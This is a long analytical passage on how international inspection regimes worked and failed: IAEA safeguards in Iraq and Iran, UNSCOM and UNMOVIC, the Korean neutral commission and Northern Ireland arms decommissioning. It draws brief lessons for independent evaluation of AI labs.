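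Concern for trade secrets explains less of the outcome than the American statement suggests, because the United States had already accepted more intrusive chemical inspections. Still, a company can lose more from a stolen microbe than from an inspector's glimpse of a chemical reactor, because a thief can grow more of the microbe. AI resembles biology here, and its secrets may be even easier to steal, since anyone who copies a model's weights has the finished product. Some checks avoid this danger. For example, an inspector can compare the digital fingerprints of two checkpoints to see whether they match, without reading the weights.

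The treaties also differed in what a country would lose by staying out. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, exporters in countries that stayed out risked losing sales, but the draft biological protocol contained no hard obligations on exports. American drug companies therefore had less reason to press their government to join. AI currently resembles the biological case, because the White House accord is voluntary and a company that turns away outside evaluators can still sell its models.

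## International inspectors in Iraq and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. In 2024 it applied its system of accounting and inspection, known as safeguards, in 190 countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. In Iraq and Iran, the governments under inspection accused inspectors of serving their enemies, and other governments went to war while the inspectors still had work to do.

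### How IAEA safeguards work

Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all its nuclear material. The five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) admit inspectors only under voluntary agreements, which cover selected facilities.

A country first declares its nuclear material and the design of each plant that handles it. It then reports every change, and inspectors compare the records with what they find. They count and weigh containers, take samples and calculate how much material the plant should hold. Suppose a plant started the year with 500 kg, received 200 kg and shipped 180 kg. It should hold 520 kg. If inspectors measure 517 kg, the 3 kg difference may come from theft or imprecise scales.

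Measurement errors grow with the size of the plant. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error could hide the loss of 80 kg, ten times the amount the IAEA associates with one bomb. Inspectors therefore also use seals, which show whether someone has opened a container, and cameras, which record what happens between visits. If a country removes the seals and cameras, inspectors have to measure everything again and may never learn what happened in the meantime.

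The IAEA's detection goals depend on the kind of nuclear material. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* describes as roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. It also aims to detect a diversion within a set time, which is shorter for material that needs less work to be used in a bomb. An older IAEA glossary, hosted by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives these periods for countries where the IAEA has not ruled out undeclared activities.

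| Material | Significant quantity | Target time for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Accounting of this kind cannot detect a plant that a country never declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared stocks at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which countries can choose to accept. It requires them to declare more, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors may visit more locations, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe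 surfaces for traces of undeclared material. Under an arrangement called managed access, the country can limit what inspectors see to protect unrelated secrets.

### Who directs the inspectors

The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, bars the director general and staff from seeking or receiving instructions from anyone outside the agency. Member states must not try to influence them, and staff may not disclose confidential information they learn through their work. The Statute does not require the same impartiality of the governments that supervise the inspectors.

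Those governments sit on the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors. Inspectors report what they found, and the Board votes on whether a country has broken its obligations. It can also refer the case to the UN Security Council. The IAEA itself has no power to punish a violator. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) stresses this limit and warns against copying the agency uncritically for AI.

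Under the model safeguards agreement, the inspected country must consent to each inspector and can object at any time, even to someone it accepted years before. The IAEA then proposes a replacement. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the director general can take the matter to the Board. Countries have less freedom to object under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Member states pay for the IAEA's regular work through fixed shares of its budget, but some inspections depend on voluntary contributions. In August 2025 the IAEA (2025) put the cost of its additional monitoring in Iran at €10.4 million a year, of which voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million, or 44%. A donor government that wanted less monitoring could have stopped contributing without a vote of the IAEA's Board, although donors did not pay individual inspectors.

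### UNSCOM's borrowed experts

After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The IAEA took on the nuclear work, and the Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for the rest. Most experts on such weapons worked for governments, so UNSCOM borrowed staff, many of them from Western countries that continued to pay their salaries. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane.

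By 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. But Iraq resisted the inspections from the start. In September 1991 Iraqi forces trapped a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team would not hand back documents about the nuclear programme.

To find out what Iraq was hiding, UNSCOM began intercepting the communications of the Iraqi security services, with help from foreign intelligence agencies. Scott Ritter, an American who led many of the inspections, resigned in August 1998 and then spoke publicly about UNSCOM's cooperation with Israeli intelligence. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence for itself. The *Washington Post* reported in March that American agencies had hidden listening equipment in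 the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, without telling UNSCOM.

UNSCOM had a legitimate reason to seek intelligence about hidden weapons. But the units that concealed weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so the same intercepts could help a government that wanted to overthrow him. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, denied that he had allowed it to spy for anyone. If the *Post* was right about the hidden equipment, his denial could have been sincere, because UNSCOM could not control what its American staff and suppliers did for their own government.

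UNSCOM left Iraq on 16 December 1998, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. The targets included sites belonging to the security services that inspectors had studied. Iraq never let UNSCOM return.

### What UNMOVIC changed

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA for 16 years, became its head.

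| Issue | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Many experts on loan from governments | UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from governments |
| Funding | Governments paid many salaries, while contributions and later Iraqi oil money covered other costs | A fixed 0.8% of the Iraqi oil revenue that the UN controlled |
| Intelligence | Two-way exchange with some governments | Governments could supply information but received none in return |
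| Oversight | A commission of experts that met about twice a year | 16 commissioners who met every three months and advised Blix, who also reported to the Council every quarter |

Iraq paid for its own inspections under this system but could not withhold the money, much as US banks pay fees for supervision without controlling their examiners. The employment rule was harder to apply, since an inspector on a UN contract might still feel loyal to a former employer at home and hope to return there. The one-way rule on intelligence partly addressed this by giving inspectors no legitimate reason to pass information to a government.

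### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

Iraq admitted the new inspectors in November 2002, under threat of an American invasion. In less than four months, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that no inspector had visited before. By 7 March 2003, the IAEA had carried out another 218 inspections at 141 sites.

UNMOVIC found some empty chemical warheads but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It also established that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, exceeded the permitted range of 150 km, and it supervised the destruction of 72 of these missiles before it had to leave. Interviews were less productive than site visits, because Iraqi scientists often refused to speak without a witness or a tape recorder.

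The IAEA could be more definite. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on 7 March that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also said that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries, and that Iraq had probably not bought its aluminium tubes for centrifuges. The American government had cited both the alleged attempt and the tubes as evidence that Iraq was dangerous.

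The inspectors withdrew on 18 March and the invasion began two days later. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country without needing its government's permission. Its main report, published in 2004, found that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, ended its nuclear weapons programme the same year and abandoned its biological one in the mid-1990s. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. Troops later found thousands of chemical munitions, but these dated from before 1991.

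The IAEA's conclusion was therefore right, and it is unsurprising that UNMOVIC found no stockpiles. But Blix had reported that Iraq could not account for large quantities of chemical agent and anthrax it had once made, and he asked for months more to resolve such questions. He had never said that Iraq was free of banned weapons. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of the weapons and kept poor evidence of it, so even a truthful declaration was hard to confirm.

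Supporters of the invasion therefore read the gaps in the accounts as signs of hidden weapons, while France, Germany and Russia thought inspections were working and should continue. The American and British governments also trusted their own intelligence more than the inspectors' lack of discoveries. Removing Saddam Hussein had been official American policy since 1998, so a favourable report had little chance of changing the decision. Inspectors who were more neutral would not have solved this problem, and a few more months of inspections would have helped only if Washington had been willing to wait for the results.

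### Iran's agreement of 2015

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when Iran did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

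In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It promised not to enrich uranium beyond 3.67% for 15 years, far below the roughly 90% a bomb normally needs. It also applied the Additional Protocol and let the IAEA monitor its mines and centrifuge workshops. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. Seven earlier Security Council resolutions were to lapse once the Council received an IAEA report on Iran's initial steps, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Iran had a strong reason to admit inspectors because a favourable finding had a large and automatic consequence.

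The agreement also limited how long Iran could argue about access to an undeclared site. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to settle a dispute. If they failed, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to advise, and Iran then had three days to comply. The commission needed only five votes, and the Western parties had five, so Iran could not block access even with the support of Russia and China. Iran also agreed to accept up to 150 inspectors, but generally only from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, and so not from the United States.

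The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018. His administration argued that it gave Iran too much and provided too little inspection, which the agreement's supporters disputed, as Wasil recounts. When the United States restored its sanctions, Iran lost much of what it had gained from accepting inspection. It began to exceed the limits in 2019, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed 27 IAEA cameras in June 2022.

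### The inspectors Iran removed

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval for several experienced inspectors. After this and an earlier removal, the IAEA had lost about a third of its core inspectors for Iran, including enrichment specialists. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the step disproportionate and unprecedented. Iran said it was responding to the United States and three European governments, which it accused of using the IAEA's Board for political ends.

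Grossi acknowledged that the safeguards agreement allowed Iran to reject the inspectors. The right to object is meant to protect a country from inspectors who might be spies or biased against it. But Iran did not have to show that any of the inspectors had done something wrong, so it could use the right to punish governments for a statement and to weaken inspections. The IAEA could send other inspectors, but they did not know the plants as well.

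### From the Board's finding to war

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which reproduces a later IAEA report in Persian.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its remaining inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA replied that a country cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

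Iran's stockpile was the most urgent problem. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kg each. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not verified Iran's stockpile for 17 months.

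Several attempts to restore inspections failed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 September 2025 | Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agree in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections |
| 20 November 2025 | The Board demands more information, and Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack Iran again, and the IAEA halts its inspections |
| 10 June 2026 | The Board again finds Iran in breach |
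| 17 June 2026 | The American and Iranian presidents sign a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium, with IAEA supervision, as part of a final agreement |
| 8 July 2026 | Trump declares the memorandum over |
| 9 September 2026 | The Board votes to report Iran to the Security Council |

Iran allowed some inspections after the June 2025 attacks. In his November 2025 statement to the IAEA Board, Grossi said that inspectors had returned to many facilities that the attacks had not damaged. A year later, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that inspectors had visited only Bushehr, a nuclear power station, since June 2025. Grossi's statement is the better evidence for 2025. According to both accounts, inspectors had not reached the bombed sites.

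Satellite images only partly made up for the loss of inspections. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, according to the report in Tabnak, but it could not tell from the images whether the vehicles carried any of the uranium. The IAEA also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had told it about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due there on the day the attacks began.

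The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions, the first time it had done so in 20 years. But China and Russia voted against the referral, and either can veto action by the Council, so the Arms Control Association thought the Council was unlikely to respond.

Iran did not change its position in the autumn. In a letter of 3 November, it said it could not resume normal inspections while Trump was threatening further attacks. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA must condemn the attacks before it could demand access to the bombed sites, according to JNS's *Iran: IAEA must condemn US, Israeli strikes before inspecting nuclear sites*. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that the dispute remained unresolved in early December and that Iran also refused to negotiate over its nuclear programme until the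 war formally ended.

### Iran's charge of bias

Iran accuses the IAEA of leaking secrets, writing reports that helped to justify the war, and failing to condemn the attacks.

Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports that Eslami accused Grossi in November 2026 of passing information to Iran's enemies. Iranian officials have also claimed that the IAEA gave Israel information that identified scientists who were later assassinated. Grossi denies that the agency leaked information used to target scientists. Orinoco Tribune's *Iran to IAEA Chief* includes his denial, although the article is sympathetic to Iran. Iran has not published evidence that would settle the matter. UNSCOM's history makes Iran's fear reasonable, but that history is not evidence against the IAEA.

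Inspectors who follow every rule could still help an attacker, because the United States sits on the Board and receives the IAEA's confidential reports, which are supposed to cover the location and quantity of Iran's enriched uranium. Iran fears that information from new inspections could help the United States choose targets, according to *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, a report by the pro-Iranian agency ABNA24. Grossi has said he is ready to consider Iran's legitimate security concerns. Reports to the Board could, for example, confirm the total stock without giving its location, although member states would then have to trust the inspectors more.

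Iran's foreign ministry accused Grossi of making the IAEA an accomplice in preparing an illegal war, according to ABC Color's *Irán acusa al director del OIEA de complicidad* (2026). The timing in June 2025 makes this somewhat plausible, but Israel must have prepared its attack long before the Board voted. Days after the attack began, Grossi also said publicly that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb. Still, the agency's report could have given Israel a pretext even if it was accurate.

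Iran's complaint about silence is only partly fair, because Grossi told the Board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter, international law and the IAEA's Statute, according to the text in Tabnak. This falls short of the condemnation Iran wants. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States praised the agency's work as "professional, independent, and impartial" in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The United States was one of the countries that had bombed the sites, so its praise is unlikely to reassure Iran.

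Iran has a better argument based on Grossi's career. During 2026 he was also seeking to become UN secretary-general, and the United States, China and Russia can each veto a candidate for that post. His candidacy does not show that he favoured anyone, but the IAEA's rules against outside instructions do not remove the incentive to please governments that can offer an official's next job. Waiting periods for bank examiners are meant to address the same problem.

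Iran and the IAEA also describe the uranium stockpile differently. Iran's mission in Vienna said the agency had never documented the diversion of a single gram, while the IAEA said in November that it could not conclude that none had been diverted. Both statements can be true. The IAEA's position is much like UNMOVIC's over Iraq's missing anthrax, except that inspectors had themselves measured the Iranian uranium before they lost sight of it.

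### Bias or lack of support

Asking whether a perfectly neutral inspector would have done better helps separate the two kinds of failure. In Iraq in the 1990s, the answer is partly yes. Iraq had obstructed inspections years before the espionage became public, so neutral staff would not have secured its cooperation. But the espionage gave Iraq a good reason to keep UNSCOM out and made UNSCOM harder for other governments to defend.

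By 2003 UNMOVIC had corrected the main faults of earlier inspections in Iraq, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement even though the IAEA was reporting that Iran complied. In both cases the inspectors lacked the support of the United States, which was powerful enough to ignore them.

Iran's removal of inspectors in 2023 exposed a weakness in a rule meant to protect the inspected country, rather than bias by the IAEA or a lack of support from the major powers. A neutral panel, for example, could have reviewed Iran's objections to particular inspectors and let those inspectors keep working until it decided.

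After June 2025 the two problems became hard to separate. Even if the IAEA could prove that it had never leaked anything, only the United States and Israel could promise Iran that they would stop bombing the places inspectors visited.

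## Neutral commissions in Korea and Northern Ireland

Iraq and Iran both complained that inspectors served hostile governments. The parties to the Korean War tried to avoid this problem in 1953 by letting each side nominate half of the inspectors, but those inspections lasted less than three years. In 1997 Britain and Ireland instead appointed a commission of a few foreigners to oversee the disarmament of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland. By 2005 the commission had confirmed that the best-armed group, the Irish Republican Army (IRA), had given up its weapons, although many people doubted its word.

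### The Korean armistice

The armistice of 27 July 1953 ended the fighting between the United Nations Command, led by the United States, and the armies of North Korea and China. It also limited what both sides could bring into Korea, to stop them using the ceasefire to build up their forces. The *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand* ("The World and Japan" Database, 1953) allowed each side to replace troops man for man, up to 35,000 a month, and worn-out weapons piece for piece. Replacements had to pass through ten ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South, where neutral inspectors would check them.

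The inspectors worked for the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. The United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The agreement counted a country as neutral if its "combatant forces have not participated in the hostilities in Korea". Poland and Czechoslovakia met this definition even though both were allies of the Soviet Union, which had armed North Korea.

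Each country appointed one senior officer to the commission. It had 20 inspection teams, ten at the ports and ten mobile ones to investigate reported violations elsewhere. Each pair of countries supplied half the officers in every team, even in teams of two. The commission could act whenever equal numbers from the two pairs were present. But the provisions on its membership and powers included no voting rule or tie-breaker, so either pair could in practice block a decision.

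The neutral commission reported to the Military Armistice Commission, which had five officers from each side and no chairman, and was supposed to settle violations by negotiation. The Military Armistice Commission could not take final action on an inspection team's report until the neutral commission had evaluated it. Two members of the neutral commission who disliked a report could therefore delay the case by refusing to agree on an evaluation.

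### Obstruction at the ports

*The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) reports that inspectors in the North had to give two hours' notice and could check only the shipments that the North Koreans announced. They could not see original documents. At Manpo, a railway station on the Chinese border, they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the North's figures exactly. This was weak evidence of compliance because the North chose which trains to announce. When Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, visited the port of Sinuiju in November 1953, he found boxes of apples and some scrap metal.

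North Korea could also have brought weapons in elsewhere. Grafström thought effective control would need about a hundred inspection sites on each side instead of five. James Lee, a former adviser to the United Nations Command, later wrote that there was strong evidence that the North had imported weapons and aircraft by other routes.

Inspections in the South worked better at first, although Grafström found the United Nations Command careless in its reports on weapons. From April 1954, inspectors there faced restrictions similar to those in the North. South Korea's government had never regarded the commission as neutral. Around the start of 1955, the government's chief of police urged the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave the country because he could not guarantee their safety.

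### The aircraft at Uiju

In one case, disagreement among the commission's members and obstruction by the inspected side made each other worse. On 12 October 1953 the United Nations Command asked the commission to inspect the airfield at Uiju, in the North, because it had intelligence that North Korea had smuggled in jet fighters packed in containers after the armistice.

The armistice required the commission to investigate without delay when either side asked, but the Polish and Czechoslovak members refused to send a team. They argued that one side could reject an inspection, then objected to the wording of the request. A team eventually reached the airfield but did not search the surrounding area. It found no containers with aircraft inside.

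The base did have fighters, so the commission had to determine when they had arrived. The Swiss member asked for the airfield's flight records, and the base commander refused. The Czechoslovak members then proposed reporting that the aircraft had been there since the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign this without evidence, and the commission sent no report.

A fifth member with a casting vote could have sent the team sooner and produced a majority report. But a vote could not have forced the commander to hand over his records, which were the best evidence of when the aircraft had arrived. Balanced nomination still reduced the consequences of his refusal, because the commission could not agree even to report it. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, must report such a refusal.

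Deadlock sometimes worked against the North. In August 1953, North Korea and China asked for an inspection of three prisoner-of-war camps in the South, where they said the United Nations Command was obstructing the North Korean Red Cross. The commission could not agree on what its team had found there either.

### The end of inspections

The United Nations Command increasingly saw the commission as an obstacle to its rearmament. In early 1955 its commander proposed dissolving the commission and dropping the limits on reinforcements. The Defense Department supported him, but the State Department considered the proposal politically and legally undesirable, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief* (1955). Sweden and Switzerland also thought the commission was ineffective, but resisted American pressure to leave because leaving would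 have strained their relations with China and the Soviet Union.

On 31 May 1956 the United Nations Command announced that it was suspending inspections in the South. Its representative, General Robert Gard, pointed out that the North had submitted 162 reports on weapons while his side had submitted 1,969, and that the North's reports never mentioned aircraft, which made them look badly incomplete. Gard also claimed that his side had cooperated fully, but the restrictions in the South contradict this.

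A compromise may have been possible. According to *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State* (1956), British diplomats reported that China would accept a Swedish plan to withdraw the commission to the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas but keep mobile teams available. The United Nations Command went ahead anyway, and the last teams left the ports within days.

Time's *The End of 13D* reports that on 21 June 1957 Major General Homer Litzenberg told the North Koreans that his side no longer felt bound by the limit on new weapons. The armistice allowed changes only by mutual agreement, so this decision and the earlier suspension both breached it. Poland and Czechoslovakia wanted the commission to condemn the decision, but Sweden and Switzerland argued that doing so was outside its mandate, and the commission again reached no agreement.

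The commission stayed on without inspecting anything. Jonsson thinks its presence still helped keep the peace, and both Koreas came to want it to remain. Czechoslovakia belonged to it until 1993 and Poland until 1995, according to Dodis, a collection of Swiss diplomatic documents.

### Foreign commissioners for Northern Ireland

The IRA fought for about 30 years to end British rule in Northern Ireland and unite it with the rest of Ireland. Unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, were reluctant to share power with Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, while the IRA kept its weapons. In January 1996 an international panel called the dispute over weapons a symptom of "the absence of trust", according to the text on PA-X, a database of peace agreements. The panel recommended an independent commission to oversee disarmament, which all sides called decommissioning.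 The commission was to be acceptable to all parties, according to the *Initial Report* of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning.

The British and Irish governments created the commission by treaty in August 1997. They jointly appointed its members and funded it, and could end it only by mutual agreement, according to the Department of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Establishing the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2000). Neither government could therefore dismiss the commission over a finding it disliked.

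By 2000 the commissioners were the Canadian general John de Chastelain, the retired Finnish brigadier Tauno Nieminen and the former American diplomat Andrew Sens. De Chastelain was British by birth and went to school in England and Scotland, according to The Irish Times' *Commission had sought May 2000 as arms deadline*. The IRA still worked with him, which suggests that it cared more about his conduct than his background.

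The treaty also granted legal immunities and barred the commissioners and their staff from disclosing what they learned unless the commission authorised it. An amnesty protected people who handed over weapons, and the law prohibited the commissioners from recording serial numbers. These rules made disarmament safer for paramilitaries but deprived police of evidence that might have solved murders.

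### The arms dumps

The IRA was not ready to destroy weapons in 2000, so it offered to let outsiders inspect some of them. The inspectors were Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, a senior member of South Africa's African National Congress, which had once been an armed movement itself. All the Northern Irish parties approved them, according to The Irish Times' *Weapons inspectors in office for a year*.

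In June 2000 the IRA showed Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa three arms dumps, the Mail & Guardian reported. In their *Report on the First Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps* (Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa, 2000), they described "a substantial amount of military material" in safe storage. They wrote that they had ensured nobody could use the weapons undetected, but they did not explain how. They returned twice and reported in October 2000 and May 2001 that nobody had tampered with the dumps.

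The inspectors could confirm that known weapons stayed where they were, much as the IAEA does with seals on nuclear material. They could not tell how many other dumps existed, because the IRA had chosen which ones to show them. David Trimble, then the leading unionist politician, accepted the inspections as a way to build confidence but still wanted a timetable for putting the weapons permanently out of use, according to The Irish Times' *Inspections of dumps are not final answer says Trimble*.

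### The failed deal over photographs

The IRA put some weapons beyond use in October 2001, April 2002 and October 2003, as CAIN's *Reports and Statements by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* records. On the third occasion, de Chastelain would describe the weapons only as light, medium and heavy ordnance. Trimble found this too vague and halted a planned political deal. De Chastelain later explained that he needed to keep the IRA's trust so that it would continue disarming.

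In December 2004 the British and Irish governments published a plan for Sinn Féin to share power with the Democratic Unionist Party, by then the largest unionist party. The IRA would disarm completely, and the public would eventually see photographs of the process. Ian Paisley, the Democratic Unionist leader, had said that the IRA should be humiliated. The IRA considered photographs a humiliation and refused to allow them, and the deal failed.

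Photographs would have proved less than many unionists hoped. They could have shown that the IRA had destroyed particular weapons, refuting any claim that the whole event was invented, but not whether more weapons remained elsewhere. Both sides cared about the photographs largely because they would have made the disarmament look like a surrender.

### Two clergymen as witnesses

In July 2005 the IRA announced the end of its armed campaign and said it would disarm completely. It invited two clergymen to watch, the Catholic priest Father Alec Reid and the Reverend Harold Good, a Protestant and former president of the Methodist Church in Ireland.

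The work took several long days in September. De Chastelain and Nieminen handled every weapon, and the commission made an inventory. Its report of 26 September, printed in full in The Irish Times' *IICD report*, described very large quantities of weapons, including machine guns, missiles and explosives. The commissioners' answers in CAIN's *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005) show that they had stronger evidence for some conclusions than for others.

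| Conclusion | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The weapons the commission saw are permanently out of use | Direct observation by three commissioners and two clergymen | Whether the public could trust all five |
| The IRA handed over everything it had | The IRA's assurance, estimates by the security forces and the condition of the weapons | Weapons that were lost, or that members kept without permission |
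| The IRA would not rearm on this scale | De Chastelain's personal opinion | Everything about the IRA's future intentions |

De Chastelain had some evidence for the second conclusion beyond the IRA's word. Much of the ammunition was loose and of many different sizes, as if members had gathered it from separate hiding places. He had also heard indirectly from the security forces that IRA members were searching the country for weapons.

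The comparison with the security forces' estimates was weaker than it sounded because the estimates were broad ranges. If the forces had estimated between 1,000 and 1,400 rifles and the commission had counted 1,050, the count would have fallen within that range even if the IRA had kept 350. The real figures remain secret. De Chastelain admitted that he could be wrong, but the report concluded firmly that the IRA had met its commitment.

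The clergymen could not close this gap because they had no special knowledge of what the IRA owned, but they made it much harder to argue that the commission had invented or exaggerated what it saw. Each would also have lost his standing in his own community by lying. Ireland's prime minister called them "men of integrity" in a statement published by CAIN.

### How unionists and republicans responded

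Paisley was unconvinced. He complained that there were no photographs and no inventory, and argued that witnesses the IRA had accepted could not be independent. A similar objection applies to almost any witness to voluntary disarmament, since the group disarming will not admit someone it distrusts. Unionists might have had more confidence if they had chosen the Protestant witness from a list the IRA had approved.

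The IRA announced only that it had put its weapons "verifiably beyond use". De Chastelain stressed that the IRA had never called this surrender. A journalist told him that the IRA was telling its members it had destroyed dummy weapons. If this was true, secrecy was helping the IRA's leaders with some of their followers while making unionists more suspicious.

### The inventory

De Chastelain told the same press conference that the commission would give the inventory to the two governments once all the paramilitary groups had finished disarming. He explained that no group wanted to appear to be moving faster than its rivals. He also assured unionist voters that they would eventually be able to see the inventory.

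The commission closed in March 2011 without giving the inventory even to the governments, and the US State Department now holds the records. Paterson's *Written Ministerial Statement Final Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* quotes the commission's explanation that details could "encourage attacks on those groups which have taken risks for peace" and deter others from handing over weapons. 4NI's *Last Decommissioning Report Published* (2011) reports that Northern Ireland's First Minister, a unionist, criticised the omission.

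Republican News' *Weapons and security bodies are decommissioned* (2011) suggested other reasons for the secrecy. An inventory could have embarrassed Sinn Féin and helped breakaway republican groups. It could also have confirmed suspicions that the main loyalist groups, which were on the unionist side, had kept many of their weapons.

The commission may have been right about the danger, but its reversal was unfair to people who had been asked to wait for the evidence. As with METR's redacted report on Anthropic, the public received a conclusion without most of the evidence, but in Northern Ireland the verifier, rather than the inspected party, decided what to withhold.

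De Chastelain believed that the IRA would not have disarmed without confidentiality. The IRA's refusal to allow photographs, even when a political deal depended on them, supports this view. The Ulster Defence Association, the largest loyalist group, also gave up weapons in January 2010, while the details of the IRA's disarmament were still secret. That is consistent with his view, although the group had other reasons to disarm.

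### A separate body to judge behaviour

The decommissioning commission dealt only with weapons. De Chastelain said politicians had often advised him to stick to his mandate and stay out of politics. A separate body, the Independent Monitoring Commission, reported on whether paramilitary groups were still committing crimes and could recommend penalties for political parties linked to those groups. The British government chose two of its four members, and the Irish and American governments chose one each. The monitoring commission began work in January 2004 and published its 26th and final report in July 2011 (Independent Monitoring Commission, 2011).

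The commission's findings had political consequences. After its first report in April 2004, the British government cut public funding for Sinn Féin and for a small party linked to loyalist paramilitaries. In February 2005 the commission blamed the IRA for stealing £26.5 million from a Belfast bank, and the House of Commons then suspended the allowances of Sinn Féin's members. In October 2006 the commission reported that the IRA's leaders had abandoned terrorism. This helped the governments persuade Paisley to enter government with Sinn Féin, which he did in May 2007.

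Sinn Féin rejected the monitoring commission as biased and objected to its reliance on police and intelligence sources. If the decommissioning commission had also accused the IRA of robbing a bank, the IRA might well have stopped dealing with it. Dividing the work let one commission criticise the IRA while the other maintained a relationship with it. The governments and Parliament kept the power to impose penalties.

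The two bodies also provided a check on each other. The Irish Times' *Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* recounts that in early 2006 the decommissioning commission examined new intelligence about IRA weapons and stood by its earlier finding. Soon afterwards the monitoring commission said it had received reports that the IRA had kept some weapons. By April it had concluded that the IRA had given up everything under its control, which left open what individual members might have hidden. Of the two, only the decommissioning commission had seen the weapons, but unlike the monitoring commission, it did not receive operational intelligence.

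### How much the design mattered

| Choice | Korea | Northern Ireland (decommissioning) |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Each side nominated two countries | Two governments jointly appointed foreigners after consulting the parties |
| Decisions | Two equal blocs with no tie-break | Three members without opposing blocs |
| Access | Mainly shipments that the inspected side announced | Weapons that the paramilitaries produced |
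| Publication | Reports to a commission that was itself evenly divided | A public conclusion with secret details |
| Judging the parties' wider conduct | No separate body | A separate commission |

The better result in Northern Ireland was due only partly to the commission's design. The IRA's leaders had decided to disarm and could expect political benefits from doing so, whereas both sides in Korea wanted to rearm. Neither commission could search freely for hidden weapons, so each depended heavily on cooperation.

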